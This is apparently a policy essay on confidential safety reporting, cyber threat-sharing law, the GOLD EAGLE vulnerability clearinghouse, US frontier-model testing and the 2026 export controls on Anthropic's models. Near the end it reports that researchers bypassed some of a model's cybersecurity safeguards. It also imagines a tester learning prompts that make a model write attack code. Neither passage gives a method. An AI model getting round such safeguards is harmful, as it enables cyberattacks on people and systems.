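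The FAA can still punish a violation that it learns about in another way, for example from radar. Here a separate policy gives pilots a further reason to report. The FAA may record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
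- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that they filed the report, so only the pilot can link the report to a name.

The FAA and the courts have enforced these conditions. In 1979 Lowell Ferguson, a Western Airlines captain, landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming. He later claimed the waiver, but the FAA suspended his licence. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the suspension because his conduct had been reckless and therefore not inadvertent.

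### Airline programmes and the Comair case

Many airlines run reporting programmes with the FAA. An employee reports a mistake to the airline, and a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides what to do, often choosing extra training over punishment. The airline can follow up with the employee, which ASRS cannot do once it has returned the identification strip. But the airline also keeps records that others may want.

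A 1996 law, 49 U.S.C. 40123, forbids the FAA to disclose safety information that people gave voluntarily if the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage them from giving it, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with safety. Part 193 of the aviation regulations sets out how the FAA designates information as protected. The FAA may still release protected information to correct a continuing hazard or support a criminal investigation.

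This protection did not help Comair, a regional airline, in court. On 27 August 2006 the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Lawyers for the victims' families asked for safety reports that Comair's employees had filed under its programme, which might show that other crews had warned the airline about similar confusion.

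Comair argued that the reports were privileged, but in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline to produce them. The 1996 law restricts disclosure by the FAA, but the families had requested the reports from Comair. The court declined to create a privilege that Congress had not created. But in 1997, a federal court in Florida had recognised a qualified privilege for similar reports in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia.

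The families had a good reason to want the reports, and nobody broke the law in handing them over. But an employee who had heard that the programme was confidential may not have known that the promise covered the FAA's copy and not the airline's. An AI developer could face the same problem if a law stopped a government tester from disclosing its findings but did not cover the copy sent to the developer.

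### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 because companies were reluctant to tell the government or one another about attacks. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks an attack.

Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing such information under the Act, and competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. The government may not release the shared information under freedom of information laws. Officials may not require companies to share, or make a government contract depend on sharing.

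The Act also has a purpose clause. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies may use the information "solely for" these purposes:

- protecting computer systems
- identifying a threat, its source or a security flaw
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- protecting children from serious threats
- investigating and prosecuting crimes that arise from those specific threats, as well as hacking, fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

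The list is broader than the Act's title suggests. CDT, a digital rights group, objected that the government could use information shared for cybersecurity to investigate other crimes. The Act states these uses openly, but a company that reports an attack may still find that it has helped an unrelated espionage case.

Federal, state and local governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement action. For example, if a power company reports that attackers got in through an old server and gives the address they used, a utility regulator may not rely on that report to penalise the company for the way it lawfully ran its network.

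The bar has three main gaps:

- Regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the information to develop or implement rules. The power company's submission could therefore help justify a new rule on old servers.
- The bar protects lawful activities and those that follow mandatory standards. If running the old server was illegal, the company is on weaker ground, although ordinary regulatory enforcement is not among the permitted purposes either.
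- Other reporting duties still apply, as the U.S. Code makes clear. If another law requires the company to report the break-in, the regulator can use that report.

Congress was less careful than the FAA about who receives the information. It made the Department of Homeland Security the main entry point and barred the president from adding the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), as another. But Homeland Security must automatically share the information with several other departments, including Justice and Defense. Companies must first remove unrelated personal information, but the Act does not require them to remove their own names. Their protection therefore depends mostly on officials obeying the law, whereas ASRS keeps the FAA from using a report against its author by removing the author's name first.

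Inspectors general must report every two years on how agencies used the information, including how often it supported a prosecution. Recent reviews had not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025).

### A protection that keeps expiring

The Act had a ten-year sunset clause, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods since 2025.

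| Date | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed, during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

The Act nearly lapsed a third time on 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, explains that the Senate's funding bill extended the Act but the House's did not. Congress settled on the Senate's date of 11 December, so the protections continued without a gap.

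Section 702's sunset clause gives critics leverage over a government power, whereas the sunset clause for cyber threat sharing could cost companies a legal protection that the government promised them. If Congress misses the deadline, information that companies shared before the lapse stays protected under a separate clause of the U.S. Code, but information they share during the lapse may not be. A Senate bill from autumn 2025 would have retroactively protected information shared during the first lapse.

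The main obstacle to a long renewal is a demand from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, that has little to do with the Act. He wants any long-term extension to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that a House provision in the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, and that 35 industry groups have asked negotiators to keep the provision.

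The lapses are a rough test of whether companies need the protections, and the reported effects were smaller than the industry had warned. Companies kept sharing during the first lapse, though they had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in.

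The lapse lasted only six weeks, however, and companies with established arrangements may have expected Congress to restore the law, as it did. A permanent lapse could have a larger effect. Nobody can easily count the companies that never started sharing.

It is also unclear how well the Act covers AI, which it does not mention. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported experts' concern that companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools because they are uncertain about liability. Daniel believes the current definitions could cover much of what is needed, but would like them to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a draft bill that would add AI threats to the definitions and extend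 the Act to 2035.

### GOLD EAGLE

Frontier models can now find software flaws faster than engineers can fix them, and several teams may waste time on the same flaw. On 14 July 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for such flaws, under Executive Order 14409 (White House, 2026). The order also deals with government testing of frontier models.

The Treasury hosts the clearinghouse, with support from the Defense Department and Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and agencies report flaws. Staff verify each flaw and remove duplicates. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.

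A senior White House official told reporters that the 2015 Act makes GOLD EAGLE possible and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The Act matters to the effort because it deals with several risks of sharing information about flaws. A company that reports a flaw in another firm's product may worry that the firm will sue. Competitors that plan fixes together may worry about antitrust law, and everyone involved has reason to fear that a freedom of information request could expose an unfixed flaw.

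It does not, however, create the clearinghouse or specify how it should work. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued in September for the programme's documents, points out that the government has not named a law authorising it. The law firm Wiley Rein suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contract terms might protect participants if the Act lapses. But a contract between a company and the Treasury would not stop a third party from suing.

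SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the government had also not explained how it would protect the data or which agency would run GOLD EAGLE from day to day. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the programme will share every flaw in the same way or how it will affect what regulators expect of companies.

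These gaps matter because a list of unfixed flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The executive order gives the NSA's director a role in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA also spies on foreign networks. In March 2026 the administration said it was pursuing more offensive cyber operations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026).

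Suppose a company reports a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry also uses. The NSA might prefer to delay the fix and use the flaw to break into the ministry's network. The Act's list of purposes seems to rule this out in most cases, since breaking into a ministry does not protect anyone's computer system. But another clause provides that the Act does not affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities", and the NSA could try to rely on it. There is no public evidence that any agency has used GOLD EAGLE in this way. A published deadline for telling the maker about every confirmed flaw would make such use harder.

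Submissions may also reveal the capabilities of the model that found the flaws. If a developer reports 400 serious flaws in a month, officials can infer that its model is very good at hacking. The Act would probably stop them from using the submissions to restrict the developer's lawful business, but they could still act on their own tests of the model.

### Whether use bars shield wrongdoers

The main objection to barring the use of reports against the people who file them is that it protects some who deserve punishment. A careless pilot can avoid a suspension by filing a report, and a company that neglected its security can tell the government about an attack without giving regulators a case against the company.

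The aviation rules address most of this objection. They exclude crimes and accidents, and the waiver is unavailable for deliberate or reckless conduct or to a pilot with a recent violation. The waiver does spare some people whose honest mistakes the FAA would have discovered anyway. This drawback is modest because the FAA can still record the violation, which makes them ineligible for another waiver for five years.

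The cyber Act's protection is broader in one respect, because it applies even if the company was careless. A bank that ignored warnings for years gets the same protection for its submission as one that did everything right. But only the submission is protected, so a regulator can still inspect the bank, demand its records under other laws and punish it on that evidence. The harder problem is proving that an investigation did not start from the protected submission. The aviation rule expressly covers information derived from a report, while the cyber Act bars use of the submitted information but does not expressly cover what officials derive from it.

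How much evidence a regulator loses by barring the use of reports against the people who file them also depends on whether those people would report without the bar. If they would stay silent, the regulator loses nothing. The best evidence that protection matters comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting by aviation staff compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment. Air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Some of that rise must be due to the new duty to report, but such a duty is hard to enforce when only the controller knows about the mistake.

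ASRS's two million reports are weaker evidence. They show that pilots use the system, but many pilots probably report mainly to qualify for the waiver. NASA also cannot confirm most accounts, and the number of reports does not show how many accidents they prevented.

In cybersecurity, legal limits on use have not been enough to keep information flowing. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was in force. The department blamed the drop mainly on one federal agency that had stopped contributing, so we can infer little from it about companies' fear of regulators.

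Congress chose mandatory reporting for the most serious events. Airlines must report accidents. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents once the government finishes the detailed rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. An operator that hides a serious attack will then be breaking the law, regardless of any protection it would have had for volunteering the information.

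## US government testing of frontier models

The US body that tests frontier models began as a small unit of the standards agency NIST, with no power to block a model's release. NASA similarly has no power over pilots' licences, which is partly why it can collect reports of their mistakes. The testing body was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

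The US government still tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. But it now also uses the tests to track competition with China, and the National Security Agency and the White House have taken over much of the authority for testing.

### Three names and a longer list of purposes

A 2023 executive order by President Biden established the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* summarizes its job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide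 for public transparency about the tests.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute survived. That May, the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios (2025). The name announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left out "safety". NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

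The latest name follows an executive order that replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" across the government. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA's rush to comply with the same order. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the main change of purpose probably came in 2025. CAISSI's tasks are now to:

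- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international SI competition"
- look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
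- work with other agencies on evaluations, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help the United States dominate international standards.

The guidelines and the tests for dangerous capabilities are close to the AI Safety Institute's original work. Assessing Chinese models takes the same skills, though the results may be more useful to trade officials than to safety staff.

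Opposing foreign regulation is a different job from testing models, and the two could conflict. If a European regulator wanted developers to test for a risk that CAISI's scientists consider serious, the scientists would have reason to support the rule, but their employer might regard it as a burden on American companies and want them to argue against it.

CAISI also took on a role in government purchasing. According to NIST, it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

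The government announced most of these purposes openly, but Congress did not vote on them. The EU, by contrast, had to pass a new regulation each time it widened Eurodac's purpose. An executive order created the AI Safety Institute, so the next administration could rewrite its mission without new legislation. Bills in Congress would now establish the body in law.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

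NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. CAISI tests models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and testing may take place in classified facilities. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The results are meant to inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition, and to encourage developers to improve their products.

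An official who uses a test result to judge how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones is therefore acting within the stated purpose. The announcement includes no limit on other uses. It has no equivalent of the aviation rule against using a report to punish its author, no end date for access, and no provision for an outside audit.

The agreements may contain such limits, since lawyers for large companies would probably have asked for some protection before their clients handed over an unreleased model. But the public has only the announcement, which the Commerce Department removed from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

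The missing terms matter because other agencies take part in the testing. Suppose an analyst from a military hacking unit joins a two-week test of a model that does not refuse requests. She learns which instructions get it to write working attack code, then returns to her unit. Once the unit has its own access to the model, she can use what she learned, even though she copied no data and kept no login. Governments that lent inspectors to UNSCOM gained knowledge in a similar way.

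### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending computer networks, including the clearinghouse that became GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 deals with testing.

It first directs the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. NIST, which houses CAISSI, is only one of the bodies they must consult.

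These agencies then set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The rest is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a new model is above the threshold. If it is, the order allows the developer to give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. For example, a company that plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 May could give officials access from about 1 April. The developer and the government choose the partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

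The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes these protections as critical for developers that want to stop their models from spreading further. The word "use" is the closest the order comes to banning particular uses, but the order does not name any that are forbidden.

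The general provisions at the end of the order create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that suspected misuse of its model would have to rely on a contract or another law. They also leave every agency's existing legal authority intact. Western Australia's promise about SafeWA failed for a similar reason.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not prevent them from using other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the new testing process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

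If officials and the developer still disagree when the 30-day limit expires, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the developer would do so knowing it could face legal and financial retaliation. A voluntary review can work much like a licence if companies are afraid to ignore the result.

### The unpublished framework

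The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, and on 4 August White House staff went through it with selected companies. They did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives an account based on people briefed on the meetings:

- A covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer does not release it for others to download and run, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
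- Only a limited number of government employees may access a model during the review.
- The government must store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who accesses them.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That might give the government less time with early versions, though developers could still supply versions with fewer safeguards.

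The access rules are similar to those Charnock and colleagues recommend, but Axios describes no outside auditor for the logs and no ban on particular uses. The logs could also be incomplete, as the FBI's were for Section 702.

Companies not invited to the meetings did not know what the framework required. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. One objection, reflected in the article's title, is that large companies that have seen the rules can plan for them, while smaller competitors have to guess. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

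Protect Democracy, the non-profit that also wants the GOLD EAGLE documents, filed a freedom of information request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

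The suit first produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement reached in September.

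The government did have to describe the withheld records in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is seven pages long and is dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. They drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office.

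The executive order had announced the government's role in choosing partners, but that role goes well beyond measuring a model's capabilities. A bank that officials leave off the list may get a powerful defensive tool later than its competitors, and it has no published criteria to check or challenge.

The government justifies its secrecy partly by citing the freedom of information exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That exemption plausibly covers customer lists if companies submitted them under the Act, but it is harder to see why it would cover a framework that officials wrote themselves. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by early November.

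### Why assessments of Chinese models kept appearing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, this was a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. In a letter released later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised its findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

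But CAISI published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July. That month, it also published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. Either officials had partly lifted the pause by then, or they had never applied it to Chinese models.

The second explanation seems slightly more likely. In early December, NIST's news page listed no assessment of an American model since the reported order. Chinese models are also easier to write about, because CAISI can download the ones it assesses without promising the developer anything. An American company shares an unreleased model in confidence and may object if the government publishes the model's weaknesses. This difference does not fully explain the gap, since CAISI could publish results on American models after their release if the developers agreed.

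NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) can inform both safety work and chip export policy. It reports that the model would help develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It also reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall capabilities of an American model from December 2025 and the cyber capabilities of one from February 2026. An official working on chip exports could read this as a gap of roughly four to six months. A chart in the assessment tracks the best American and Chinese models over time.

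The findings on Chinese models have become narrower. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test these models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked in an August letter why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship.

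CAISSI still publishes research, although some press accounts have since reported that it has stopped altogether. It continues to issue guidance on methods, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extent to which a model helps someone do harm. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. But CAISSI appears to have stopped publishing results on particular models. In late November, the latest assessment on its main page was still the one on GLM-5.2 from July.

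### Who the staff answer to

CAISI has had unstable leadership in 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has filled in since then.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

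In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The AP's sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Supporters think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both could happen, since a White House that pays more attention to the tests may increase their funding and take more interest in the results.

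The new arrangement leaves less separation between the people who run tests and the people who decide how to respond to the results. Cairncross's office receives the customer lists used to choose trusted partners, and he now also helps manage the testers. The aviation scheme avoids this overlap by keeping NASA and the FAA separate.

Informal requests add to the problem because they may leave no record. A White House official could phone a tester and ask for a finding to be softened, whereas a formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could question.

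### Secrecy, speed and the NSA's two roles

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is convincing for the benchmark itself, because tasks that test whether a model can break into a power grid may also teach people how to do it.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the rules on access. The government could publish how long testers may keep a model, which agencies may use it and what they may not do with it, without disclosing any hacking tasks. It could also publish the criteria for trusted partners without naming them.

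The government also wants to move quickly. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would hold back innovation. Long reviews can also harm security by delaying defenders' access to a model that finds flaws in their systems.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can spot it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

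This would be an improvement because the centres do not depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

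Another reason for an outside check is that the NSA spies on foreign networks, and so has an interest in early access to models that are good at hacking. If the agency set the threshold lower than safety required, developers would offer it more models before release. There is no evidence that it has done this, but people outside the government cannot check a classified threshold.

### Documented changes and feared ones

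The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Test results inform the government about international competition | Stated openly by NIST |
| The NSA's director decides which models count as covered | In the text of the executive order |
| Officials clear customers for early access | Shown by the government's index of withheld records |
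| CAISSI has stopped publishing results on particular models | Its public pages fit this, but the order to stop comes from unnamed sources |
| Staff answer informally to the White House | Reported by the Associated Press from unnamed former officials |
| Officials change findings to suit the industry | A fear, with no reported example |
| Agencies use evaluation access for espionage or cyberattacks | A fear, with no reported example in the accounts above |

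The new competition purpose and the NSA's role are hard to call function creep by Koops's definition, because the government announced both, so people could object, and several did. The pause on publishing and the informal reporting line fit the definition better, because they change whom the tests serve and the public learned of them from unnamed sources.

The lack of known examples of espionage is not very reassuring, because the access logs are secret and any operation would be too. Intelligence agencies can also buy frontier models, which gives them less reason to misuse test copies. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

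A test copy can still have advantages over a purchased one, since it may arrive weeks earlier and refuse fewer requests, and the developer's sales contract may bar certain operations. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications, so a tester may legitimately get a model to write attack code. An access log would record that the tester had used the model, but an auditor would also need to see the prompts and know what happened to the code to tell a test from preparation for an attack.

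## Export and supply-chain powers used on Anthropic

In 2026, the US government twice used security powers against Anthropic that Congress had written mainly to counter foreign threats. In March, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two new Claude models after researchers at another company bypassed some of the safeguards on one of them.

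The June restriction is closer to function creep in evaluation, because it began with a test result. The March dispute was about whether a developer can forbid particular uses of a model that the government holds. Developers may also want to forbid particular uses of the copies they hand over for testing.

### Three weeks in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

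| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes Commerce's letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
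| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The order applied only to foreign users, but these included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

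### What an "is informed" letter is for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It usually publishes rules on what needs a licence, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs one. That requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

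Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Secrecy and speed make sense for such sales. If officials learn that a company is about to ship chips to a missile laboratory, a letter can stop the shipment that day, while a public rule would take longer and warn the buyer.

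In Anthropic's case, Commerce cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 allows it to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, but the order treated a Canadian paralegal the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The second provision fits better, because a model that is very good at hacking could well be an emerging technology essential to national security. But both provisions are part of export law, so Commerce also had to show that using the models counts as an export.

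### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, only the answer goes to Canada. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. US law also treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Whether the order is legal therefore depends largely on whether answering someone's question releases the model to them.

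Past practice mostly suggests that export controls do not cover remote access. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power.

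Commerce could reply that access amounts to release, because a foreign company could use it to copy the model by distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version of ordinary software with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A better argument for Commerce is that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" for reasons like this. But the argument supports blocking dangerous answers, and the order also covered a foreigner asking for help with a spreadsheet. To justify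 a complete ban on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether access to a model is an export. The department could therefore try again to treat such access as an export.

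### How a safeguard test led to the order

Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Normally a tester reports such a finding to the developer, which fixes the problem. This time the finding also reached the government, which used it as grounds to restrict the whole model.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed export controls only after the company refused. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". If that was accurate, officials had good reason to act quickly, because the model was already available to the public.

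Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could match Fable 5 on the most serious part of the finding. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could already get from other models.

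That comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers found. Officials may have feared that a similar bypass would unlock more of the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic describes as better than that of nearly all human experts. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, answered that the finding exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5 and that nobody had yet found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful requests.

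S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order relied on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. That would make government testing part of the basis for a trade restriction. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The think tank CEPA writes that American and British officials had also reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

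These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's evaluation to know whether it supported a ban on all foreign users.

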